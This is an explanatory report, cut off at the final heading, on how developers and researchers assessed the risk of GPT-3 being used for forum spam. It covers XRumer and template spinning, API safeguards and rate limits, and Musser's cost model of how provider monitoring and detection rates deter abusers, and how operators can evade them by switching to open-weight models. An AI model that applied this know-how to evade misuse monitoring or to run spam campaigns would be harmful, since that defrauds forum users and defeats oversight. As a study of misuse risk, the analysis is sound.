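# Language models as a tool for spam and fake forum comments: how the threat was assessed around GPT-3

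## How forum spam worked before language models

Forum spam is a post or comment placed on a discussion site to promote something, whatever it says. It can be a list of casino links or a friendly testimonial from an invented customer. It appears on message boards, blogs with open comment sections, wikis, guestbooks and large platforms such as Reddit. Spammers automated most of the work early, but they could not automate fluent writing. So when OpenAI presented GPT-3, a program that writes readable English on request, in 2020, its developers, security researchers and forum users had reason to ask whether forums would soon fill with advertising and fake comments. The reassuring answer is that generated text lets spammers post more but adds little value per post. How far that holds depends on what a spam campaign involved before 2020 and how much of it was writing.

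A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that continues or answers the text a user supplies. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that had learned to predict the next word from 8 million web pages. To find pages worth learning from, OpenAI took those that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma, the score a forum gives a user or comment based on other users' votes. About half of GPT-2's samples on familiar topics were reasonable, but it could do badly on technical ones. Because OpenAI worried about misuse, it at first published only a much smaller version. Nine months later it released the full model as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its parameters and run it without supervision.

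GPT-3, at 175 billion parameters, was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2, but the more interesting change for a spammer was in how it was used. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that a user could state a task in plain words, or give a handful of examples, and GPT-3 would carry on from there with no retraining. With GPT-2, OpenAI had suggested further training on Amazon reviews to get product reviews with a chosen star rating. OpenAI also sold access to GPT-3 through an API instead of giving the model away (OpenAI, 2020). Customers sent text over the internet to the model on OpenAI's computers and got text back, and OpenAI could watch, limit or cut off their use. It listed spam and astroturfing (paid messages that pose as spontaneous public opinion) among the uses for which it would end access.

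### What the spam is for

*The Nuts and Bolts of a Forum Spam Automator* (Shin, Gupta and Myers, 2011) describes two ways a forum post can benefit a spammer. Readers may click on the link, and a link on a respected forum can raise the spammer's site in search results even if nobody clicks it, because search engines rank a page partly by the number and standing of the pages that link to it. Forums suit this purpose because a search engine cannot simply blacklist a site full of useful discussion.

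The second motive, raising search rankings, seems to have dominated in the 2000s. For *A Quantitative Study of Forum Spamming Using Context-based Analysis* (2007), Niu, Wang and colleagues set up three unmoderated blogs as bait and collected comments for about a year. They got 41,100, of which two were legitimate. Most of the spam arrived after the researchers had stopped posting, when there was little left to draw readers, and they concluded that most comment spam aims at search rankings rather than immediate visits. The method somewhat favors that result, because inactive blogs mostly attract spammers who want links rather than readers. Still, spammed forums did rank highly in searches. The researchers combined 190 popular keywords with the names of common forum programs, and for 189 of them spammed forums appeared in the top 20 results.

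Other campaigns try to persuade readers. *Serf and Turf* (Wang, Wilson and colleagues, 2012) studied two Chinese websites where customers paid people to post advertisements and favourable comments while posing as ordinary users. Forum posts made up 23% of such campaigns on the larger site and 57% on the smaller one.

People also buy and sell the accounts themselves. For *Dirty Jobs*, Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues (2011) bought about 35,000 e-mail accounts from eight freelancers. They found that one seller had already used the addresses to open Facebook and Craigslist accounts and post from them. Some of the other batches were months old, which suggests that sellers kept a stockpile.

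### The stages of an automated campaign

The best description of forum spam software is Shin and colleagues' study of XRumer, a commercial program that was popular on forums about manipulating search rankings. They ran its demonstration version against a forum on their own server and took the rest from its documentation, because testing the full version would have meant spamming real sites. Their account therefore covers what the program was built to do. They did not measure how often it succeeded, which they thought depended heavily on the spammer's skill.

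A spam campaign began with a list of target forums. To build it, a companion program sent keywords to search engines and collected forums on a matching theme. The match mattered because filters and moderators are less likely to block or remove a post that fits the forum's subject.

XRumer then registered an account on each forum, filling in the form with an invented name and interests and answering the confirmation e-mail. It could send its traffic through proxies, intermediary computers that hide the sender's internet address, so blocking one address did not stop the campaign.

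Many forums also used a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. XRumer solved the weaker image puzzles itself and could send the rest to services that employed people to solve them, at about $1 per 1,000. Some forums asked a text question instead. XRumer could handle three kinds: simple sums, requests to retype a phrase, and trivia such as the capital of the United States. It answered trivia only from a stored list, so a forum owner could stop it with an unusual question until the spammer added that question to the list.

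XRumer gave spammers very little help with writing the message. The spammer had to write a text with alternatives in it, such as {Hi!|Hello!|What's up!} for the greeting, and XRumer picked one each time. It could also switch the greeting to French on a French site and add typing errors. XRumer then logged in and looked for a discussion whose title contained the campaign's keywords. If there was none, it tried general sections such as "Off topic", and if that failed too, it posted under the most visited topic.

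Some forums refused links from any account that had not yet made five to ten legitimate posts, so XRumer could build a harmless history first. Of the five spam programs that Shin and colleagues compared, only XRumer could do this. One method used two accounts, one to ask a question and the other to answer it, which also let an advertisement pass for a reply someone had asked for. A newer function, still in testing, picked out questions from real users, searched other forums for an answer on the same theme, and posted that, since XRumer could not write a relevant reply itself. On sites with votes, making an account look trustworthy with harmless comments before using or selling it for spam is called karma farming.

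Some of the signs that gave XRumer away were in its web requests, so a forum owner who knew them could have recognised the program without reading its posts. It used an outdated version of HTTP, the protocol browsers use to request pages, and on its first visit to a site it sent an empty cookie, where a browser would have sent none.

### Template spam and its weakness

Before language models, spammers usually varied a message by swapping words and phrases into a fixed text, which produces template spam. One buyer in Motoyama and colleagues' data offered $1.50 per article for articles in this form and gave a sample about choosing a credit card. In the sample, "apply" could be replaced with "go for", "lend oneself", "put on" or "employ". Two earlier slots had two and three options, so half a sentence had 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 versions. Some of them made no sense, such as those about what sort of credit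 card "to lend oneself for".

Spammers evaded duplicate detectors by replacing words with synonyms. The detectors compare short runs of words, so a synonym in every run breaks the match. Any nonsense this produced mattered little if the text was meant only for search engines. *DSpin* (Zhang, Wang and Voelker, 2014) examined The Best Spinner, a popular tool for substituting synonyms, which cost $77 a year and used a dictionary of about 750,000 synonyms. One advertiser offered to vary and post 500 articles for $5.

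The weakness of a template is that most of its fixed wording appears in every copy. All 30 versions of the credit card sentence contain "of credit card to". Zhang and colleagues extracted the tool's dictionary and compared articles mainly by the words the tool could not replace, which let them match texts that looked different. On a set of heavily abused wikis, they classified 36% of the valid pages as products of such tools and another 32% as exact duplicates. Nearly half of the spam they found was therefore plain copying, presumably because many spammers saw no need to vary their text on sites where nobody was checking.

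Pitsillidis, Levchenko and colleagues showed in *Botnet Judo* (2010) that the template behind e-mail spam can also be recovered without a dictionary. They ran captured spam programs in a closed environment and collected their outgoing messages. Their software found the fragments that occurred in every message, classified each gap between them as random characters or a choice from a fixed list, and wrote a single pattern that covered every combination. About 1,000 messages were enough, which one busy program could produce in under a minute. The resulting filters caught virtually all later spam from the same template and, in the tests, flagged no legitimate mail.

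That result only partly applies to forums. The moderator of one small board never sees 1,000 messages from the same template and cannot easily run the spammer's software in a laboratory. A filter that pools comments from many sites is better placed to detect templates. In both settings, though, repetition makes template spam detectable, and more volume makes the repetition easier to find.

### Paying people to write

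Spammers who needed better text hired people. Motoyama and colleagues collected 842,199 job postings from February 2004 to April 2011 on Freelancer.com, where buyers describe a task and workers bid for it. They read a random sample of 2,000 and judged 29.2% to be "dirty", meaning the job served to abuse some web service. They also posted their own jobs to see what workers would charge.

| Item | Price around 2011 |
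|---|---|
| Hotmail account | $0.007 |
| Gmail or Facebook account | $0.07 |
| Craigslist account with phone verification | $4.25 |
| 1,000 solved CAPTCHAs | about $1 |
| Link on a blog | $0.30 |
| Link on a forum | $0.50 |
| Article of 500 words | $3.00 |

These figures are rough. Except for the CAPTCHA price, which is a market rate, they come from bids on the researchers' own postings. Items often drew fewer than ten usable bids, and many workers bid a token amount in public and negotiated in private. The article price is, however, consistent with the $2 to $4 that buyers had been offering for about four years. Link prices varied far more, depending on where the link was placed. Buyers who insisted on more careful placement offered nearly $5 for a link on a moderately well-ranked page, and one offered over $25 for a link on a page near the top of Google's ranking scale.

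Writing was by far the largest abusive category, at nearly a tenth of the sample. Motoyama and colleagues attribute the demand to search engines having learned to detect automatically generated articles, so that people who wanted their links to count had to pay for human-written ones. To test the quality, the researchers ordered six articles on skin care from each of ten workers. The texts were understandable and on topic, and half of the workers met the requirements on length, keywords and originality in at least five of the six. The researchers also had a freelancer reword the conclusion of *Dirty Jobs*, and they published that version with their original in a footnote.

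Text that filters could not recognise as machine-made was worth money, but most of that money went into articles aimed at search engines. The evidence suggests that even posts written by people did poorly on forums. On the two Chinese sites, customers paid people an average of $0.27 and $0.19 per forum post. Wang and colleagues bought some small campaigns themselves, advertising an iPhone dealer, a holiday in the Maldives and a raffle. Workers submitted 318 forum posts, which brought 46 clicks, while 290 posts in instant-message groups for the same three offers brought 509. The researchers suspect that administrators of popular forums quickly deleted the posts, but they did not measure deletions, and forum readers may simply have ignored the offers.

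### Where a text generator fits in

A language model helps a spammer most directly with composing the message. It can write a new text for every post, so a filter has no shared template to detect, and some later spam systems did replace the template with a model. It can also build an account's posting history. XRumer had to search other forums for text that roughly fitted, whereas a model can answer the question someone asked, from hundreds of accounts, without copying anyone. It can also handle the worded questions at sign-up, because it doesn't need a prepared list of them.

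A language model helps much less with the rest of a spam campaign than with writing the posts. The spammer still has to find forums, obtain e-mail addresses and hide the origin of the traffic. GPT-3 took in only text, so image puzzles still went to solving software or to people who charged a tenth of a cent per puzzle. Phone verification cost more, and a language model can't supply phone numbers. Motoyama and colleagues put the retail price of a phone-verified Gmail account at around 25 cents, several times that of an ordinary one.

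Rewording a spam post does not hide its link. A spammer who wants search ranking has to post the same web address, or one of a limited set, repeatedly, so filters can look for the address and ignore the surrounding text. Pitsillidis and colleagues cite a study of one e-mail spam network in which the advertised domains appeared on a blacklist after 18 minutes on average. A post that recommends a product by name without linking to anything avoids this check, so better text ought to help this kind of forum spam most.

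## What developers and researchers predicted between 2019 and 2022

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it named four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). It did not estimate how likely any of them was. OpenAI knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, so it defended withholding GPT-2 mainly as a way to gain time for discussion.

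Over the next three years OpenAI and a few outside groups tried to find out how serious these dangers were. Most were interested in political propaganda and usually mentioned spam only in passing.

### Watching for misuse of GPT-2

OpenAI soon decided to release GPT-2 in stages. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November, and it looked for signs of misuse between releases. This could delay wider access only for a limited time, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

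*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), which accompanied the final release of GPT-2, gives the fullest account of what OpenAI looked for. The researchers consulted security experts and policymakers, built demonstrations of possible abuses, and monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They sorted potential abusers into three tiers. The lowest tier was people with few skills or resources, who might be ideologues or just curious. The middle tier was people who could program well enough to build a malicious product, such as a webspam tool or a forum spambot. The top tier was "advanced persistent threats", a security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state agencies.

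In forum spam, the two lower tiers are hard to separate because one competent programmer can equip many incompetent spammers. XRumer's developers, for example, sold the software to customers who did not need to know how to program.

Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 in the forums they could read, but no direct misuse. The discussion followed press coverage of GPT-2 and had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. Some discussed using GPT-2 for what the researchers called "high-volume/low-yield operations like spam and phishing", but none appeared to have written code for this. Programmers had already connected GPT-2 to Reddit and the chat service Discord, though, and shared their tools publicly. Solaiman and colleagues thought these tools had a high potential for abuse but posed little immediate risk, since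 fitting them into a working operation would take time. They concluded that the threat from the two lower tiers was less immediate than OpenAI had believed.

This result is limited evidence about spam. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that their monitoring could miss skilled criminals and governments. They monitored forums that organise hate movements, which are a good place to find propagandists and trolls, but they do not mention monitoring any forums about manipulating search rankings, where XRumer was popular. Commercial spammers could have experimented with GPT-2 without leaving a trace in the places OpenAI monitored.

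GPT-2 needed a good deal of human supervision to produce convincing messages consistently, and Solaiman and colleagues expected this difficulty to encourage someone to build a public API for generating text at scale. They compared such a service to LOIC, a simple program that let people without technical skills help flood a website with traffic. They warned that an easy interface could likewise put language models into the hands of unskilled abusers, though they could not say when. OpenAI launched its own API seven months after this warning, with restrictions meant to prevent such abuse.

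Solaiman and colleagues also noted that large platforms such as Twitter, Facebook, Google and Microsoft already relied heavily on metadata. Metadata is information about a post other than its words, such as how quickly the user typed it or how many accounts share an internet address. This gave them "some reassurance" that a change in how people produce content would not by itself lead to major abuse. The reassurance is weaker for small message boards, because the volunteers who run them have far less metadata to work with.

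When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. It also said the full model was hardly better than the version it had released in August. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version. OpenAI added that misuse would become more likely if the output of such models became more reliable and coherent.

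### The risk assessment in the GPT-3 paper

GPT-3's output was more coherent, and Brown and colleagues gave misuse its own section in the paper that introduced the model. They borrowed their framework from computer security. An analyst lists the threats and their potential impact, assesses how likely each one is, and combines the two into a judgment of risk. In the simplest version,

risk = likelihood × impact.

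Under this formula, a small harm that is almost certain can rank alongside a disaster that is very unlikely. This matters for spam, which is about as certain as any form of online abuse but rarely does much damage per post. Brown and colleagues discussed possible misuses, the people who might attempt them, and those people's incentives, but did not put numbers on likelihood or impact.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, lists spam among the potential harmful uses of language models, along with misinformation, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent student essays and pretexting (inventing a story or identity to win someone's trust). Brown and colleagues argued that many of these abuses depend on people to write text of sufficient quality, so a language model that can write such text could make them easier and more effective.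 They called it a "concerning milestone" that GPT-3 could write several paragraphs that readers had trouble telling from human writing.

A shortage of writers holds back spammers only where a person or a filter will check the writing. The shortage matters for some spam, such as the articles that buyers on Freelancer.com ordered from human writers to satisfy search engines. It matters much less for the spam on abused wikis, where Zhang and colleagues found a lot of plain copying.

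To learn how people with low or moderate skills might misuse GPT-3, OpenAI monitored forums and chat groups on misinformation tactics, malicious software and computer fraud. These groups are closer to the spam business than the hate forums of the year before. OpenAI had found plenty of discussion of misuse after GPT-2 came out, but fewer experiments and no successful deployments since then. As before, the discussion rose and fell with media coverage. Brown and colleagues judged that the threat from this group was not immediate, but that a significant gain in reliability could change this.

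Well-resourced groups don't usually discuss their work in public, so OpenAI asked professional threat analysts about these groups. The analysts had noticed no change in the groups' operations since GPT-2. They thought language models might not be worth a large investment yet, because nobody had shown convincingly that the models were much better than existing ways of producing text, and methods for controlling what a model wrote about were still at an early stage.

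This evidence concerns GPT-2 and its contemporaries. Abusers had not yet been able to try GPT-3, so their lack of interest in weaker models did not show what they would do with a stronger one. Brown and colleagues seem to have understood this, since they expected that researchers would eventually develop models consistent and steerable enough to interest malicious users more.

Brown and colleagues observe that abusers choose methods that are cheap, easy to deploy and easy to scale. Phishing is popular for this reason, and language models would probably make it cheaper still. Brown and colleagues call phishing "high-yield", whereas Solaiman and colleagues had called it low-yield. Both descriptions can be right, because a phishing campaign may earn a lot for the effort involved even though almost every message fails. Arguments about spam contain the same ambiguity. Neither group worked out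 what a spam post earns, a question that users of the discussion site LessWrong took up when they considered forum spam.

Brown and colleagues saw unreliable output as the main obstacle to misuse. GPT-3 picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a good comment once and nonsense the next time. They imagined a disinformation bot that is coherent 99% of the time. Its operator would save a lot of writing but still need a person to find the incoherent 1%, which would limit how far the operation could grow.

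The need for a human editor was a real constraint on covert marketing but never much of one on crude link spam, because covert marketers had more to lose. Suppose a spammer generates 1,000 comments and ten of them are nonsense. If each comment goes out from a throwaway account, the spammer can post them all unread and lose those ten, probably far fewer than moderators will delete anyway. An operator who has spent months building up an account's karma risks more, because one absurd reply may expose the account.

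### Attention turns to political text

The next assessments covered extremism and state propaganda. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) tested whether GPT-3 could write material for recruiting violent extremists. They worked at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, which had already studied GPT-2 for OpenAI. They had access to GPT-3 through OpenAI's programme for academics.

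"The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models," a 2020 paper by Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, compares GPT-2 and GPT-3 in a way that is also useful for judging spam. To make GPT-2 imitate extremist manifestos, McGuffie and Newhouse had to collect many of them and train the model further for 10 to 12 hours. Its output then sounded like a manifesto whatever the prompt. With GPT-3, they could supply a few examples of the text they wanted and get more like it within seconds. To avoid selecting only the best samples, they reported the result of their first or second attempt at each prompt.

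Some of the examples given to GPT-3 were threads from Iron March, a neo-Nazi forum that existed from 2011 to 2017. GPT-3 could not process a long thread in full, but it could continue part of one, writing replies from several invented users with different views. It could also start new threads on subjects that suited the forum. In another test, GPT-3 answered questions about the QAnon conspiracy theory neutrally at first, but answered like a believer after being given three slanted question-and-answer pairs.

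McGuffie and Newhouse's forum test extends easily to advertising, which they did not assess. XRumer's operators could already have one account ask a question and another answer it, but they had to write the exchange themselves. GPT-3 could write it for them and add a few more participants to make it look natural. McGuffie and Newhouse judged the output by reading it and did not show it to anyone on a live forum, so their test does not establish whether real forum members would have been fooled.

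"The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models" (2020) described OpenAI's safeguards as strong and treated unsupervised copies of GPT-3 as the greater concern. It warned that without safeguards, extremists would probably be able to use such a model effectively after little experimentation.

The largest of these studies was *Truth, Lies and Automation* (2021), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. It tested GPT-3 on six tasks that occur in disinformation campaigns, sometimes on its own and sometimes with a human operator who wrote the prompts and edited or selected the results.

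| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | CSET's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Varied short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human involvement |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story based on, say, a headline | Good, and consistent after further training |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten from another point of view | Reasonable, in a small test |
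| Seeding | New conspiracy stories in the style of QAnon | Good imitation of the style, unknown effect on followers |
| Wedging | Messages aimed at groups defined by, for instance, race or religion | Credible within minutes, with human help |
| Persuasion | Messages meant to change opinions on two international issues | Some survey respondents changed their positions, with human help |

Reiteration, the task GPT-3 did best, is also the one that most resembles forum spam. The operator has one message and wants it in many different wordings, which spammers had been using templates to produce. Micah Musser, one of the CSET researchers, told SC Media, a security news outlet, that GPT-3 still tended to drift off topic in long texts, its main remaining weakness, but that this hardly mattered to someone flooding Twitter with short messages.

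In the persuasion test, the share of respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected.

There are good reasons not to apply this result to advertising. Musser and a colleague, Andrew Lohn, cautioned that they could not yet say whether GPT-3 was as convincing as a human writer, or whether any tweet containing an argument would have shifted respondents' opinions. The survey also covered topics that don't usually stir partisan feelings, on which opinions may be easy to change. And its respondents were shown the messages, whereas a forum post has to get past moderators and attract readers. Even the posts that Wang and colleagues commissioned from human workers drew very few clicks.

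CSET did not expect GPT-3 to replace human propagandists. According to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), its researchers thought no existing autonomous system could replace all of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that interfered in the 2016 American election. They saw the advantage in scale and in trying many variants of a message. Spammers can use both, and those paid per click or sale learn fairly quickly which variant works, whereas a propagandist has to guess at changes in opinion.

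CSET reached much the same view on countermeasures as Solaiman and colleagues had in 2019. Because GPT-3's writing was so hard to tell from human writing, the researchers advised platforms to target the fake accounts that spread the messages rather than try to work out who or what had written them. They also called their results a low-end estimate, since a government with more resources and no scruples could probably get more out of such a model.

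But they had governments in mind as the adversary, which affected how they assessed other groups. Lohn told SC Media that computing costs might make large campaigns too expensive for commercial groups. He was thinking of a billion tweets, enough to be a noticeable share of the posts on a social network. A company praising its own product on a dozen forums needs only a few hundred posts, so his argument does not apply to it.

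### Safeguards on the API

OpenAI opened the GPT-3 API in June 2020 as a private beta for customers it had approved. Anyone who wanted to build a product on GPT-3 also had to pass a review before launch. According to OpenAI, reviewers asked who would use the product, how risky it was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse and how open-ended it was. Open-endedness was especially important for spam, because an application that returns large amounts of text on any subject can be used to produce spam, whatever its developer intended. OpenAI therefore preferred applications that kept to a narrow topic, had a person check the output, or limited the length of inputs and outputs.

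OpenAI's rules for applications were strict. In a 2021 thread on OpenAI's own forum, *Can i Launch an app for blog content creation?*, one user quotes limits of three generated texts per action, nine per minute and 135 per hour for each end user of an application. Another user explains that an application may suggest ideas for a blog post but may not write the whole post. At one stage, OpenAI's guidelines also generally ruled out tools that produced a paragraph or more, unless the format, such as a recipe or cover letter, was too specific to reuse for general articles.

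These limits would have hindered someone trying to fill websites with articles, but they would have done little to stop a forum spammer who had passed the review. At 135 texts an hour, one user could have generated all 318 forum posts in Wang and colleagues' experiment in less than two and a half hours. Most spam comments are also shorter than a paragraph. The review and the threat of losing access probably deterred spammers more than the limits did, at least while OpenAI admitted customers a few at a time.

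In November 2021 OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for GPT-3, saying its safeguards had improved enough to let developers in supported countries sign up and start experimenting immediately. It still reviewed applications before launch, and its new content rules banned spam, which it defined as "Unsolicited bulk content". That definition fits mass link-posting better than covert marketing, which may involve only a single fake testimonial. A separate ban on false or misleading content could cover the testimonial, but OpenAI would have to know it was fake.

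OpenAI continued to shift its controls from approval towards monitoring during 2022. According to the list of changes in its *Usage policies*, it simplified its rules for article writing in January, stopped making developers wait for approval in October and stopped requiring them to register applications in November. In June, OpenAI and two other developers, Cohere and AI21 Labs, published *Joint recommendation for language model deployment*, which advised developers to prohibit harm through spam, fraud and astroturfing, and to enforce the ban with measures such as rate limits, filters, application approval and monitoring for unusual activity.

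### What OpenAI reported in March 2022

By early 2022, OpenAI had nearly two years of experience with customers. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it reported that it had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. OpenAI had designed its rules and detection around the abuses it expected, such as misleading political content, but it also encountered "spam promotions for dubious medical products" and role-play of racist fantasies. Both had featured less prominently in its early risk assessments than influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion.

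OpenAI foresaw spam. It named spam in its first announcement of GPT-2 and banned it on the day the API opened. Its mistake was one of emphasis, because the early assessments focused mostly on adversaries who could do greater harm and gave comparatively little attention to the most likely ones. The retrospective mentions, without naming them, some abuses that OpenAI had anticipated but had not expected to be so common. Medical spam fits that description, since people who sell dubious pills online already have websites, accounts and a constant need for new text, and so can use a language model immediately.

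OpenAI also misjudged the risk from short texts. It had focused on long texts and capped the length of GPT-3's output because people in past influence operations had written long misleading texts by hand. When it allowed longer texts in a pilot study, it found that the caps had made little difference to how often users broke its rules. Its staff came to think that short posts which amplify misleading content, or draw more people to it, could be the greater danger. CSET's results from the year before support this view. It was also predictable from forum spam, since a comment that recommends a product needs only a sentence or two.

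This is OpenAI's account of its own product, and the company had a commercial interest in showing that it could catch abusers because it had just opened the API to far more customers on the basis of its safeguards. Its admissions of error are easier to believe than its claim of success, since it gained little by making them. "Hundreds of actors" is also hard to interpret because OpenAI did not say how many were spammers, how much text they had generated or how many others it might have missed. It had tens of thousands of developers by November 2021, but an "actor" could be a developer or one of a developer's users, so the two figures can't be used to calculate a rate of abuse.

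The retrospective also covers only what happened on OpenAI's computers, so it leaves out anyone running GPT-2 or another open-weight model elsewhere. Even for its own customers, OpenAI could see the text GPT-3 produced but knew much less about what happened to it afterwards, including whether a forum deleted the post or a reader bought the advertised pills.

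## What a language model does to the cost of a post

OpenAI and its outside reviewers expected language models to make spam cheaper, but they rarely estimated by how much. The relevant figure is the text cost, meaning what it costs a spammer to produce one usable post. Lohn and Musser, in *Disinformation at Scale*, their talk at the 2021 Black Hat security conference, estimated it from the price of hardware. GPT-3 was too big for any single graphics processor, and they put the cost of enough processors to run one copy at about $50 an hour. GPT-3 took about 50 milliseconds to write a token, which is a word or part of a word, so a message of 30 tokens took 1.5 seconds and cost

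1.5 × $50 / 3,600 ≈ $0.021.

At that rate, the 318 forum posts in Wang and colleagues' experiment would have cost less than $7 to write. Lohn and Musser imagined a large propaganda campaign in which an operator writes 1% of the messages on a network that carries 850 million a day. Writing those 8.5 million daily messages would keep 150 copies of GPT-3 running around the clock and cost about $65 million a year. The operator would also need some 350,000 accounts, each posting once an hour.

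The $65 million figure explains why Lohn doubted that commercial groups could afford large campaigns. It was probably too high even in 2021, because it was based on each copy of GPT-3 writing one message at a time. Companies that run language models handle many requests at once on the same processors, which makes each request much cheaper.

### Musser's comparison with human writers

Whether two cents is cheap depends on what the spammer would otherwise pay. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) compares language models with paid propaganda writers. If a writer earns w dollars an hour and produces L posts an hour, each post costs w/L dollars.

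Musser took figures for wages and output from press reports and job advertisements about Russian operations, mostly the Internet Research Agency. Wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, and output from 5 to 25 posts an hour. A post therefore cost between $0.06 and $1.91, with an average of $0.44.

That average covers two different kinds of work. At Cyber Front Z, an operation apparently linked to the Internet Research Agency, a reporter who got a job in 2022 was offered $1.41 to $2.78 an hour to write 20 to 25 comments an hour, or between 6 and 14 cents a comment. The agency's Twitter staff in 2014 earned more and wrote only five or six tweets an hour, so each tweet cost between 58 cents and $1.09. Forum spam is closer to the Cyber Front Z work. Wang and colleagues found prices under 30 cents per forum post in China, which also suggests that $0.44 is on the high side for spammers.

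To estimate the cost of generating a post with a language model, Musser assumed a length of about 40 tokens. At 2023 prices, such a post cost $0.0024 with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and $0.0006 with Cohere. For operators who ran a model on their own equipment, Musser allowed up to ten times the higher figure, or $0.024 per post.

If nobody checks the output, posts written by a model are much cheaper than posts written by people. Even an operator who first spends $600 on adapting a model gets the money back after about 1,400 posts.

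Musser thought most operators would want a person to read each draft before posting it. A reviewer who works a times as fast as a writer costs w/(aL) per draft. Each draft also costs c to generate, and only a share p of the drafts is good enough to post, so the cost of one usable post is

(w/(aL) + c) / p.

(Musser uses α for a, and IC, short for "inference cost", for c.) The language model saves money when this cost is less than w/L. Since c is usually small compared with wages, that is roughly when a × p > 1. If a reviewer is five times as fast as a writer, the model saves money as long as fewer than about four in five drafts are thrown away.

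| Symbol | Meaning | Musser's range | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | $3 |
| L | Posts a person writes per hour | 5 to 25 | 10 |
| a | Speed of reviewing relative to writing | 2 to 10 | 5 |
| c | Cost of generating one draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 | $0.002 |
| p | Share of drafts that are usable | 0 to 1 | 0.75 |

With the example values, a post written by hand costs $3/10 = $0.30. Reviewing a draft costs $3/(5 × 10) = $0.06, and generating it adds $0.002. Dividing the total by p = 0.75 gives about $0.083 per usable post, a saving of 72%. The two methods break even when p is 0.062/0.30, or about 0.21.

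Because the values are uncertain, Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from the ranges. On average, a language model broke even when 25% of its drafts were usable, and in 95% of the draws the break-even point lay between 12% and 51%. With 75% usable, an operator who needed ten million posts saved about $3 million, or a little over two-thirds of the writing costs. Musser estimates that a highly reliable model could save up to 70%. The dollar figure is much less certain than the percentage, ranging from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

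GPT-3 had probably already passed the break-even point. Musser cites an experiment in which researchers used it to write 18 propaganda articles and found only two irrelevant to the intended argument. That makes 89% usable, though Musser admits that relevance is a low standard.

Nearly all the uncertainty in the break-even point comes from a, the speed of reviewing. Musser had no data on how fast propagandists review drafts and took the range from studies of programmers who use code-completion tools. For short comments the true value may well be higher. A worker at Cyber Front Z had two and a half to three minutes for each comment, while reading a 40-token draft takes perhaps ten or fifteen seconds. The advantage shrinks if the reviewer has to edit the draft or spend time on the prompt, since Musser counts both as reviewing.

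### What monitoring adds to the cost

Musser represents the risk of losing API access with two more quantities: λ, the probability that the model's developer detects the misuse from any one draft, and P, the cost of getting access again. Musser supposed that a new account would take between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, worth $6.84 on average. The expected cost of a usable post then becomes

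(w/(aL) + c + λP) / p.

In the example above, an hour and a quarter of the worker's time costs $3.75, which gives these results:

| Detection rate per draft | Average number of drafts before a ban | Cost per usable post |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | – | $0.083 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $0.088 |
| 1% | 100 | $0.13 |
| 4.3% | 23 | $0.30 |
| 10% | 10 | $0.58 |

At a detection rate of 4.3%, the operator saves nothing by using the model instead of paying people to write. Musser's full calculation gives a similar result. Monitoring has little effect at detection rates below 0.1% and a noticeable effect between 0.1% and 1%. If 75% of drafts are usable, a rate of about 4% removes the incentive to use the model, though the plausible range is 0.9% to 12%. A rate of 10% was enough to remove it in almost every case, but CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists*, Musser's plain-language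 summary, says that rate would be extremely hard to reach.

Covert advertising would be even harder to detect. A request for a hundred slanted posts about a war looks suspicious, but a request for a friendly paragraph about a phone case looks like ordinary marketing work. Developers can check how much text a customer generates and how repetitive the requests are, but a small campaign may not stand out on either measure.

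All these figures assume that the operator's only alternative is to hire writers. An open-weight model is a better alternative, because nobody can ban the operator from using it. If 70% of its drafts are usable, against 75% for the monitored model, the open-weight model in the example costs $0.062/0.70, or just under 9 cents, per usable post. The operator will switch once monitoring adds more than about 0.6 cents to a post, which happens at a detection rate of around 0.12%, and better detection will then add nothing more to the operator's costs.

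For a campaign of ten million posts, Musser estimated that ideal monitoring could cost the operator between just under $1 million and $3.5 million if there were no open-weight alternative. With an open-weight model 90% as reliable as the monitored one, the cost fell below $250,000. The paper also gives $740,000 for when the two models are 75% and 70% reliable, which is hard to reconcile with its own formula. Average inputs give about $100,000, but most of the deterrent effect is gone with either figure.

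In 2023, open-weight models mattered less to small spammers than to large propagandists. Musser put the expense of setting one up, and perhaps training it further, at $600 in one scenario. Compared with using an equally good API with a detection rate of about 0.1%, that expense paid off only after about 130,000 to 250,000 posts. Someone promoting a product on a dozen forums would have used the API and accepted the small risk of a ban. Training a new model of GPT-3's size made financial sense only above roughly 410 million posts, so no spammer had a reason to try.

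### How far the figures apply to forum spam

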